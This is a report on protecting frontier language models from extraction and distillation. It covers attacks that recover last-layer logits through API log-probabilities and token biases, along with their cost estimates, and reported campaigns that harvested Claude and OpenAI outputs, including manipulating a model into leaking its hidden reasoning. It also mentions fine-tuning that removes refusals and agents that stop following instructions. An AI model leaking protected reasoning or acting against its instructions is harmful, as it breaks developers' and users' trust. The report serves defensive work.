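An attacker can recover a pair of logits this way with at most 52 queries, if the service always picks the top token, its scores stay stable and the attacker knows their approximate range. The attack worked on all 128 test inputs with each of three popular serving programs, though the model was small. The developer can remove the leak by subtracting the largest logit from every logit before adding biases.

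### Why one layer does not lead to the rest

The last layer is exposed because it produces the logits by matrix multiplication alone. Each earlier layer includes nonlinear steps, so its effects don't simply add up in the output. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to a second layer.

Researchers have recovered whole networks from queries, but only small, simple ones. Their methods change an input slightly and observe how the output changes. A language model accepts only whole tokens, which an attacker cannot change by small amounts, and the existing techniques do not work on its attention and normalization steps. Jagielski and colleagues also showed that some networks are hard to extract in principle. They constructed a kind of network that responds to only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. With 8-bit inputs and only 30 units in the first layer, extracting such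 a network could take 256¹⁰ queries, or about 10²⁴.

The main obstacle to recovering all of an ordinary model's weights is that nobody knows how to solve the equations that relate them to the API's answers. Collecting as many numbers as a 405-billion-weight model has weights would take 81 billion answers with five log-probabilities each. At $10 per million single-token answers, that comes to about $810,000, far less than such a model costs to train.

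Even fully recovering the last layer is hard. In most models the hidden vector has a fixed length before the final multiplication, so the logits lie on the surface of a many-dimensional ellipse. An attacker who found that ellipse could remove much of the uncertainty in G. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, found the ellipse for a model with one million weights. They estimated that the queries would cost over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a 70-billion-weight model at GPT-4 Turbo prices, followed by thousands of years of calculation. Better algorithms could shorten the calculation, but according to *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026), the number of queries still grows with the cube of the hidden dimension. The last layer also holds only 1.5% of the weights in that 70-billion-weight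 model (8,192 dimensions by 128,256 tokens).

Theoretical results are more encouraging for an attacker who only wants to match the model's outputs. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) proves that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn a close approximation of any model whose logits have a certain low-dimensional structure. But a polynomial amount of work can still be enormous, and the proof assumes a kind of access to logits that commercial APIs don't give.

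### How each API feature changes the risk

| Feature | What it gives an attacker | Sensible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Logits or log-probabilities for every token | The hidden dimension and most of the last layer, from a few thousand answers | Do not offer it |
| Log-probabilities of the top few tokens | Most of the distribution when the model is confident | Final answers only, never with token biases |
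| Log-probability of the chosen token | A rough hidden dimension, at great expense | Alerts on unusual volume |
| Token biases | Access to the logit of any token | A short list of blocked tokens instead |
| Embeddings | Possibly the hidden vectors themselves | A separate model for embeddings |
| Fine-tuning | Clues to the training method, and a way to remove refusals | Checks on customers' training data |

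An API that returns only the top tokens hides less than it seems to. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) shows that when the API returns true log-probabilities, the uncertainty about the other tokens is limited to the total probability they share. If the top 20 tokens add up to 98%, only the division of the remaining 2% among the other tokens is hidden.

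Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Customers use them for search, and they usually come from a separate model. If a developer returned the main model's hidden vectors instead, the attacker on the toy model would know that the first two were (2, 1) and (1, 3). Those two vectors make up the missing G, so the attacker could solve for W exactly. A company that puts a private last layer on a public model has the same problem, because anyone can compute the hidden vectors. A yes-or-no classifier on a public model with 4,096 dimensions has 4,097 unknowns, so the 2016 attack applies to it directly.

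Fine-tuning access lets a customer compare the model before and after a change. According to Finlayson and colleagues' 2024 paper, if the logits change but stay in the same low-dimensional space, that suggests a new hidden prompt or an update to the earlier layers only. A small shift in the space itself suggests LoRA. For most developers, this leak is minor compared with the risk that customers will train away the model's refusals.

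### Reviewing a request to expose log-probabilities

Suppose the product team for Heron, the hypothetical model with 405 billion weights, wants to return the top five log-probabilities. A customer uses Heron to sort support tickets and wants a person to check the uncertain ones. This is a reasonable use, so the security reviewer first asks whether less information, such as a single confidence score for the chosen category, would be enough.

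If the customer needs the full feature, the reviewer estimates what an attack would cost. Suppose Heron has 16,384 dimensions and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each query uses nine tokens including overhead, and Heron costs $10 per million tokens. If customers can also set token biases, each query reveals four logits.

- Finding the hidden dimension takes about 16,384 × 16,384 / 4 = 67 million queries, or $6,000.
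- Recovering the last layer takes about 16,384 × 128,000 / 4 = 524 million queries, or $47,000.

Without token biases, the attacker has to wait for each token to come up by chance. The four extra log-probabilities are little help, because for a given prompt they always belong to the same few tokens. NightVision needed 100 billion to a trillion tokens on much smaller models, which would cost $1 million to $10 million at Heron's price. The reviewer's most important condition is therefore that no customer can use both features on the same model, even in separate requests. A block-list can replace token biases for most purposes, but it has to be short, because blocking the top tokens reveals the log-probabilities of the next ones.

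The reviewer then considers what else the numbers might reveal. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses log-probabilities to reconstruct hidden prompts. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that even the top 20 logits can reveal details of the input that the user's question did not ask about. A customer who wrote the whole prompt learns nothing new, but Heron's developer should not return log-probabilities when it has added confidential instructions to the prompt. Log-probabilities also make each answer more useful for training a copy of the model, which for most developers is a bigger concern than revealing the hidden dimension.

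Adding noise is a possible defence. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the logits so that an attacker misjudges the dimension. But this customer wants accurate confidence scores, which too much noise would spoil. The developer knows Heron's true dimension, so it can run the published attacks on its own API to test whether a given amount of noise or rounding hides it.

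Monitoring has to look at many requests together. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that each query may look plausible while the evidence builds up over time. Millions of one-token answers to strings of Braille and emoji should raise an alarm, but an attacker can spread the requests over many accounts. The developer therefore needs to combine traffic from related accounts, which means keeping more data about its customers.

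With those conditions, the reviewer can approve the request. The approval should name the exact model and its API features, and expire if either changes. Otherwise, another team could add token biases six months later and reduce the cost of finding Heron's hidden dimension from millions of dollars to $6,000.

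## Copying a model's abilities by training on its outputs

A customer who cannot calculate a model's weights from its answers can still train their own model on those answers. This is called distillation, and the original model is called the teacher and the customer's model the student. The student has different weights, and often a different architecture, but it gains some of the teacher's skill.

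Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, has legitimate uses. The US think tank CNAS (2026) cites Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image model into smaller open-weight ones, and notes that OpenAI offers distillation tools to its business customers. Adversarial distillation uses the same method, so a security team cannot recognise it from the technique alone and has to find out who is sending the requests and why.

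### Matching probabilities and matching text

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described the original method in 2015. As Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, explain, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible output, which contain more information than the single correct answer. The loss for one token is

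L = −(t₁ ln s₁ + t₂ ln s₂ + … ),

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the teacher's probabilities for each candidate token and s₁, s₂ and so on are the student's.

An untrained student that gives a probability of 25% to each token in the four-token vocabulary from the start of this reference has a loss of 1.39. The loss reaches its minimum, 0.95, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The table shows how strongly one training example pushes each of the student's logits up or down.

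| Token | Teacher's probability | Push when matching probabilities | Push when the teacher only writes "server" |
|---|---|---|---|
| server | 64.4% | +0.39 | +0.75 |
| router | 23.7% | −0.01 | −0.25 |
| clock | 8.7% | −0.16 | −0.25 |
| banana | 3.2% | −0.22 | −0.25 |

With the probabilities, the student learns at once that "router" is a reasonable alternative and "banana" is not. Hinton's method also raises the temperature of both models, which gives unlikely tokens more influence on the student. At a temperature of 2, for example, the teacher's probability for "banana" rises to 10.2%.

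Most commercial APIs return text without the full probabilities, and *DistillGuard* (2026) notes that this limits an outsider to learning from the text. The loss for an answer of n tokens is then

L = −(ln s(y₁) + ln s(y₂) + … + ln s(yₙ)),

where s(y₁) is the student's probability for the first token the teacher wrote, s(y₂) its probability for the second token given the first, and so on. This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, so the student's developer needs no special software.

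With only one written answer, "router" and "banana" count as equally wrong, as the last column of the table shows. If the teacher answers the same prompt many times at a temperature of 1, the average of this loss approaches the original loss, but the teacher would write "banana" only about once in 31 answers. Text-only distillation therefore works, but it needs far more data to convey the same detail.

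### From prompts to a trained student

Suppose a company wants a model that repairs faulty Python programs. It would work roughly as follows:

1. **Choose prompts.** The company gathers 20,000 broken programs with tests that a correct repair would pass. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), copying one skill takes far fewer queries than copying a model's general ability, which requires prompts from many fields.
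2. **Collect answers.** It asks the teacher to repair each program four times, which gives 80,000 answers.
3. **Filter.** It runs the tests and discards failed repairs, refusals and near-duplicates. If 60% of the answers survive, 48,000 remain.
4. **Fine-tune.** It trains the student on those answers with the text-only loss.
5. **Continue with reinforcement learning.** The student tries to repair new programs, and the tests score each attempt.

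The teacher's owner can observe only the second step. Libon and colleagues therefore describe an attacker by the number of queries and the number of distinct prompts available, and don't count work done on the attacker's own machines. They count queries and prompts separately because good prompts are hard to produce in large numbers, while repeating a prompt takes only another query.

Reinforcement learning after distillation matters more than early research on defences assumed. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained small models on maths problems using distillation alone, reinforcement learning alone, or distillation followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and the combination beat both.

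Their explanation uses pass@k, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. Reinforcement learning can reinforce a correct attempt only if the student makes one. A student that solves a hard problem 0.1% of the time has about a 6% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If distillation raises its success rate to 5%, that chance becomes 96%. The teacher's answers only need to make the student succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to work, because the student's developer can make it reliable afterwards.

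### Why reasoning traces and grades are valuable

When a model fixes a bug, its final answer may give only the corrected line of code, while its reasoning trace may also include the suspected causes, the checks that ruled some of them out and a mistake the model flagged halfway through. A student model trained on traces learns how to break a problem down as well as what to conclude. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, ranks the use of such traces among the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation.

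In an internal OpenAI study described in Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026), student models trained on exact reasoning traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests than those trained on summaries of the traces. This is why several developers show customers a summary and hide the trace.

A company can also use a strong model's grades to train its own model with reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every attempt. The grades are useful for tasks such as writing legal memos, which a program can't score as it can a maths answer, but a strong model can score against a list of criteria. If the company bought 150,000 grades, it could score eight attempts at each of 18,750 tasks. Hiding the strong model's reasoning offers little protection against this use, because the company needs only the grade. Each grade may be only a few tokens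 long, so counting output tokens understates its value.

### What 16 million exchanges amount to

In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It did not say how many tokens these exchanges contained. If the average answer was 2,000 tokens long, the total is

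16,000,000 × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens.

At an assumed list price of $15 per million output tokens, that would cost $480,000, plus a charge for the prompts. The table uses the same assumptions for each company.

| Company | Exchanges | Output tokens | Cost | What the company sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.3 billion | $4,500 | Reasoning, grading, answers acceptable to Chinese censors |
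| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | $102,000 | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 26 billion | $390,000 | Coding by agents, use of tools |

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed answer length. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is plausible for agents that work through long tasks. That gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together, which would cost $2.25 million to $6 million at the same price. Even the lower estimate of 32 billion tokens would be a substantial amount of post-training data, since the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion.

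The real cost was probably below list price. A later US government advisory describes Chinese companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams. By any of these estimates, the outputs cost far less than the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4, but the buyer still has to pretrain a model and pay for its own reinforcement learning.

### What exposed the campaigns

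The accounts averaged about 690 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could generate in a few weeks. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking at many accounts together. It describes prompts that looked harmless individually, such as a request to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. But variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill.

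The accounts linked to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. They also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which produced new reasoning traces to train on without access to the hidden ones. Moonshot used several kinds of account and several routes to the model, which made the coordination harder to see. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. An ordinary business customer would usually test a new model before moving so much work to it.

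Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so these companies relied on proxy services that resell access. One network controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it.

Detecting a coordinated group is easier than identifying the company it works for. Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions, based on network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the activity with the company's public product plans. These kinds of evidence are reasonable, but Anthropic described the records without publishing them, so outsiders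 cannot check the attributions.

### The advisory and OpenAI's disclosure

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from US models, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and said it makes DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading.

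Part of the advisory's account of DeepSeek cannot be right as written. It lists 12 US models from which DeepSeek supposedly took data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But V3 came out in December 2024, and the advisory dates R1 to early 2025. DeepSeek could not have trained the original R1 or V3 on answers from Claude 3.7, GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are on the list but were released in February, August and September 2025.

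The agencies may have meant later updates that DeepSeek released under the same names. That would explain some of the entries, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the stated period ended in mid-2025. DeepSeek may still have used distillation, but the error makes the list unreliable as evidence of how it built R1.

The list for Moonshot has a different problem because it includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a licence that allows people to train on its outputs. The advisory also reports that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for ordinary software development. Such use from China can break Anthropic's access rules without being distillation, so the number of requests a company made is only an upper limit on the data it collected for training.

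OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an operation to extract reasoning that the company hides from customers. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing the hidden reasoning in a form they could read, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering a database.

Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first saw low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it observed 16,000 requests that fitted the pattern from 4,000 users, an average of only four each. By 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

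OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but said it did not know whether all the activity was connected. It published no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons. That may be a good reason, because publishing the clues would help the operators avoid leaving them next time. But outsiders then have to rely on the word of OpenAI, which competes with Moonshot.

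### Whether distillation explains the progress of Chinese models

The most heated dispute concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in mid-July 2026. Within days, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build K3, according to The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026). He also alleged that Moonshot had built a platform for distilling US models on a large scale.

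Moonshot denied it. In an interview reported in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), Huang Zhenxin, who runs the company's business with corporate customers, attributed K3's performance to new architecture and training methods. These included an optimizer that Huang said made 20 trillion tokens of training data as useful as 40 trillion. The same article reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who was attacking K3 on other grounds, accepted that distillation could not account for its performance. Ball's concession carries some weight because OpenAI competes with Moonshot.

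Another Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, argued that Moonshot would have had to research, distil, train and release a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. This is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers. It is a weaker argument against the idea that Moonshot fine-tuned an almost finished model on those answers, because a company could collect them and fine-tune on them within two weeks. It also does not rule out training on answers from earlier Claude models.

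The Chinese government also rejected the accusation, insisting that the country's AI sector had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Outside researchers cited in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) were sceptical too. They pointed to the lack of public evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. DeepSeek's researchers had rebutted similar allegations about R1 in 2025.

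Interconnects gives a more general reason to doubt that distillation explains everything. A teacher's answers are hard to use well, and researchers have often seen them make a student worse. A company that collects 32 billion tokens still has to find the useful ones, mix them with its other data and test the result. But Javaheri and colleagues found that good traces improve the reinforcement learning that follows, so a modest amount of data could have a larger effect than its share of the training set suggests.

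The public evidence for large-scale collection is stronger than the evidence for any estimate of the benefit. Measuring the benefit would require training the same model with and without the teacher's answers, and only the accused companies could do that for their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI know what they sent out but not how much of it their rivals used. They also have a commercial interest in attributing their rivals' progress to copying, and the rivals have an interest in denying it.

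### Defences that hide the reasoning

Libon and colleagues divide defences into three kinds. A developer can limit and monitor accounts, mark its outputs so that it can later recognise a model trained on them, or change its outputs to make them less useful for training. Hiding or summarising the reasoning trace is a defence of the third kind. In late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI reported large improvements in protecting reasoning traces.

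Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the more specific claim that distillers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts and compared the system's robustness to that of its safeguards against help with biological weapons.

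A developer can count only the extraction it detects. If some distillers switched to a method Anthropic had not yet recognised, their tokens would disappear from the total, and the measured reduction would exceed the real one. The figure also seems to cover only reasoning. A distiller who trains on final answers, or buys grades from the model, could continue as before.

In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described layers of protection in the model's training, in its safeguards and in the company's enforcement against accounts. Webindia123 reports the results of internal tests in which automated attackers adapted to the defences:

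| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The first row shows a 270-fold reduction, but an attacker would choose whichever route worked better. The better route succeeded 54.0% of the time before the changes and 0.9% afterwards, so the practical improvement is about 60-fold, which is still large. An attacker who made 100,000 attempts would get about 900 traces instead of 54,000, and the extra attempts needed to make up the difference would make the campaign easier to notice. But OpenAI chose the attacks for this test, and a rival with more time might find better ones.

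Two of the changes show where hidden reasoning can leak. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that classifiers now check the instructions a model sends to outside tools, in case it has copied its reasoning into them. The API also discards hidden reasoning if a customer edits an earlier message in the conversation. Filtering only the visible answer would leave both routes open.

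### How further training weakens a defence

Javaheri and colleagues argue that such measures may matter less than they seem to, because researchers usually test a defence on a student model that has just finished distillation, while a real competitor would continue training the student with reinforcement learning. The team tested how this further training affects two kinds of defence.

Antidistillation sampling changes the teacher's choice of words so that a student trained on them does worse. At the three strengths tested, it lowered the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three harmed the student after distillation, but after reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings almost caught up with an ordinary distilled student and did better than a model that had never used the teacher. The strongest setting had a lasting effect, but only because it made the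 teacher so bad. Paying customers would probably not accept even a 10% loss.

Libon and colleagues had already found an easier way to weaken the same defence. Its altered answers often contain repetitive passages, and deleting them before training considerably raised the student's accuracy without further queries.

Javaheri and colleagues then gave a weak model the summaries and final answers that customers can see and had it write approximate reasoning to fill the gaps. These reconstructions had to be useful for training, but they did not have to match the hidden traces. They tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For the Claude and GPT models, they could compare the results with training on full traces. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the reconstructions did about as well on the harder maths tests as students trained on the full traces.

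This conflicts with OpenAI's internal study, in which students trained on exact traces still outperformed those trained on summaries after additional reinforcement learning, when the students had more computing for each answer. Differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Javaheri and colleagues first expanded the summaries into full traces, and they worked on maths with a student of three billion weights. OpenAI tested cybersecurity skills, and O’Shei describes its reinforcement learning as light. Nobody has yet published the obvious next experiment, which would use expanded summaries, long reinforcement learning and a large student on a task that takes an agent many steps.

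Until someone does, developers should assume that summaries slow distillers down but don't stop them. The October and November measures protect exact traces, so they do little against a student model trained on summaries and answers. Removing more information would help, but it would also make the model less useful to legitimate users, since a mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps as a distiller.

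Javaheri and colleagues see more promise in blocking whole subjects. Fable 5 refuses many cybersecurity questions, and this reportedly stopped a rival that wanted to copy its skills in that field. They think the best defence against general copying would examine many related requests together and act while the campaign is still running. They believe developers have so far mostly detected such campaigns afterwards.

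### What the defences cost ordinary customers

O'Shei objects to hidden reasoning on practical grounds. Customers pay for the reasoning tokens, and a trace often contains the earliest sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions. Someone who sees only a summary may notice later, perhaps after the agent has deleted something. Hiding the reasoning makes the model's abilities harder to copy, but it also removes a tool that the customer's security team would use.

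Blocking requests can harm legitimate customers even when mistakes are rare. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of cases, but that Anthropic can still charge a customer for a blocked request that received no answer. If the rate applies to each request, a company whose agents send 100,000 requests a day could lose up to 100 of them. When a request fails halfway through a long task, all the earlier work may be wasted.

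Anthropic has also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because distillers exploited those programmes most. Genuine students and researchers must now pass these stricter checks too, and they are less able than a large company to wait or negotiate an exception.

In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful. The most worrying harm is to customers who are wrongly suspected. They may put faulty code into a product without knowing why it fails, whereas a refusal would have let them know that something was wrong and complain. The advisory also describes distillers who test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures, so the intended targets may notice before innocent customers do. A developer that uses this measure should restrict it to accounts with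 strong evidence against them and never degrade answers where an error could injure someone.

### Why detection resembles fraud analysis

An intrusion usually leaves traces that should not exist, such as a strange process or a login from a stolen account. In distillation, the customer has a working API key, pays the bill and asks questions that the service is meant to answer. The customer breaks the rules by training a model on the answers, which happens later and outside the developer's systems.

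| | Intrusion | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What breaks the rules | The access itself | The purpose of otherwise normal requests |
| Main evidence | Records from machines and networks | Links between accounts, payments, timing and prompts |
| What to investigate | A machine or a login | A group of accounts |
| Effect of closing access | Stops the intruder | Stops collection, but the customer keeps the answers |

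Banks face a similar problem with money laundering, where each transfer may be legal and the evidence is in the pattern of transfers. AI developers can also combine weak signs. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a distillation campaign. One account shares a payment card with many others, which is 50 times as common among campaign accounts as among ordinary customers. Its prompts follow a template that is 30 times as common among campaign accounts, and its activity starts and stops at the same times as the other accounts', which is ten times as common. If the three signs are independent, they multiply the odds that the account belongs to a campaign by 50 × 30 × 10 = 15,000, raising the probability from 0.01% to about 60%.

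An inexperienced analyst would go wrong by assuming that the three signs are independent. A company running a large batch job may give 40 employees accounts that are paid for with one card, use the same prompt template and start at the same time. The three signs then have a single innocent cause, and multiplying them exaggerates the evidence. The analyst should look for signs that such a company would not produce, such as false identities, payment details shared with previously banned accounts, or a sudden move to a new model on the day of its release. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory suggests others, including new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could generate.

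Defenders can also use the content of requests to detect extraction. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* takes a batch of 1,500 queries, computes an embedding of each, and measures how much the batch as a whole differs from normal traffic. The detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of normal batches and caught every batch that consisted only of extraction queries. When extraction queries made up 10% of a batch, it caught 93.7% of batches, and at 5%, or 75 queries, it caught 59%.

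A developer could not just run this detector on all its traffic. In OpenAI's July case, the average user sent four suspicious requests in two days, so it would take about 375 such users to fill one batch. Their requests would make up far less than 5% of a large service's traffic, so the developer first has to group accounts by payment, network and timing, and then compare the content of each group. The test also used older extraction methods, with queries drawn from medical questions and encyclopaedia text, among other sources. A company that wants to copy coding skills sends coding requests, which look much more like paying customers' requests than those queries do.

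Developers need to plan for false alarms as carefully as for detection. A service with 100 million requests a day would produce about 67,000 batches, and a detector with a 0.3% error rate would flag about 200 normal ones daily. Someone has to review them, and closing the wrong account can halt a customer's business. It makes sense to start with steps that an honest customer can tolerate, such as a lower rate limit or a request for proof of identity, and to close accounts only when several unrelated kinds of evidence agree.

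Speed still matters, because the developer cannot take back answers it has already given. Webindia123 reports that OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week and shares signs of compromise with other developers. Sharing helps because one proxy service may resell access to several companies' models, and a group of accounts that looks too small to matter at each company may be obvious when the companies compare their findings. It also passes on information about customers, some of them innocent, so the company's lawyers and privacy staff need to agree on the rules before a campaign begins.

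## How long security professionals need to learn this

Anthropic and OpenAI advertise jobs protecting model weights without asking for machine learning experience. People hired without it have to learn the subject on the job, and no published study appears to have measured how long that takes. Job advertisements, practitioners' accounts and course lengths give indirect evidence, and the rest has to be estimated.

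### What employers ask for

OpenAI's job advertisement *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* gives checkpoint encryption as its first example of a project for the new hire. OpenAI asks for experience with cloud platforms, data centres and containers, but does not mention training models. The new hire could therefore start designing encryption for checkpoints without ever having seen one. For a similar job, Anthropic (2026) asks for five years of software engineering on security-relevant systems. The work can include building serialization libraries, which means dealing with the dangers of pickle, but Anthropic does not list machine learning among the required or preferred skills.

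OpenAI's job postings for *Security Engineer, Detection and Response* and *Security Engineer, Application Security* also don't require machine learning knowledge. But the detection engineers will have to work out how to spot and respond to AI agents acting across the company's systems. The posting for *Security Engineer, Agent Security* lists familiarity with AI security last, as a "nice-to-have". OpenAI wants that person to contribute from the first day, so they have to fit any study around the work.

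Employers ask for more machine learning knowledge as the work gets closer to research. Anthropic's advertisement for a *Security Labs Engineer* describes experiments lasting about six months each, such as testing whether researchers could do their work without ever accessing raw weights. Anthropic prefers people who know training and inference systems well enough to talk with researchers about their needs, but its main requirements concern software, cloud systems and experience with prototypes. In a 2025 advertisement for a security researcher, OpenAI wanted someone who knew the whole system well, from training data to chips.

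Google DeepMind has the strictest requirements. Its *Research Scientist/Engineer, Model Threat Defense* detects distillation and makes Gemini harder to distil. Applicants must have expertise in a field such as model security, post-training or model evaluation. They also need experience with either large machine learning systems or counter-abuse infrastructure, so someone who has built fraud detection could meet this second requirement. For its *Security Lead, Agentic Red Team* (2026), the company accepts a background in ordinary offensive security but also expects a deep understanding of language model architectures.

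These jobs are not directly comparable with the infrastructure jobs at the other two companies. The red team leaves conventional protection to the rest of Google, so people who protect servers presumably apply to other Google teams. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Security and Privacy, DeepMind* job is also less demanding, since it requires two years of security and privacy experience and treats AI publications as an advantage.

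Some research jobs put machine learning experience ahead of security experience. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* is for people with demonstrated deep learning experience, and cybersecurity experience is optional. In an advertisement for cybersecurity research, Anthropic first asks for security expertise with "interest or experience" in training models, then lists machine learning experience among the signs of a good fit, so a security engineer can't tell whether interest alone is enough.

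| Work | Machine learning not mentioned | Preferred | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | OpenAI, Anthropic | – | – |
| Detection and response | OpenAI | – | – |
| Product security | OpenAI | OpenAI (agents) | – |
| Red team | – | – | Google DeepMind |
| Research security | – | Anthropic, Google DeepMind | OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| AI research on cybersecurity | – | – | OpenAI, Anthropic |

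The table covers what applicants should know when they apply, and they may need to know much more six months later. The lists are also less strict than they may appear, since OpenAI introduces several of them with "You might thrive" and Anthropic tells applicants that strong candidates may lack some of the qualifications. Several of the advertisements are undated or come from third-party job boards, so some of the jobs may no longer be open.

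Interviews seem to follow the same pattern. A candidate guide to Anthropic's security teams, hosted outside the company's website, lists interviews on coding, system design and a past project. It lists no separate machine learning interview, though the "technical deep dives" could include some machine learning.

### Working knowledge or hands-on training

Employers seem to hold two views of what a security engineer needs. Nobody has publicly debated the two, so they have to be inferred from hiring and teaching.

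One view is that working knowledge is enough and people can learn it on the job. Anthropic and OpenAI act on this view when they hire for infrastructure, detection and application security. This makes sense for those roles because most of the attack vectors on RAND's 2024 list are not specific to AI, and a company can teach someone what a checkpoint is far more easily than it can give them ten years of experience with intrusions. The training company SANS makes a similar assumption in *SEC411*, a course for security staff with no AI experience.

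The second view is that people need to have trained and run models to have useful judgement. The managers who hire for anti-distillation work and AI research act on this view. In *SEC595*, another SANS course, Hoelzer makes a similar argument about ordinary security staff, reasoning that people who don't understand a tool don't know what its results mean. Students spend over 70% of the class solving problems themselves. But the course teaches them to build attack detectors, and someone guarding weights may not need the same depth.

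Suppose a researcher makes a seemingly routine request to copy a 5.67 TB checkpoint to a less guarded cluster. An engineer with working knowledge of machine learning will recognise that the file includes optimizer state and that a thief could use the weights. An engineer who has also resumed a training run will ask whether the researcher plans to resume this one. If the researcher only wants to measure the model's answers, an inference service is enough and nobody has to copy the checkpoint.

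But people can learn to ask that in an afternoon with a small model, without a research career. For infrastructure, detection and product security, the second view seems right that people should train a model, but it seems wrong if it means they need years of experience. Designing defences against distillation is harder because the engineer has to predict how a rival's student model will respond to altered answers. Even specialists misjudged this when they tested defences without the reinforcement learning that a rival would add.

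First-hand accounts don't settle how long this learning takes. In *Episode 10* of *The AI Security Podcast*, Farlow and Sadhani discuss how they learned the field. The accompanying notes list introductory videos on AI and mathematics, a beginners' machine learning course, a textbook on older methods, the paper that the hosts credit with starting much of the field, and two software libraries for attacking models with altered inputs. The notes give no durations, and they cover little about checkpoints or serving. Farlow also describes having "missed the boat" on computer hacking and hacking AI instead, which differs from a senior security engineer's route.

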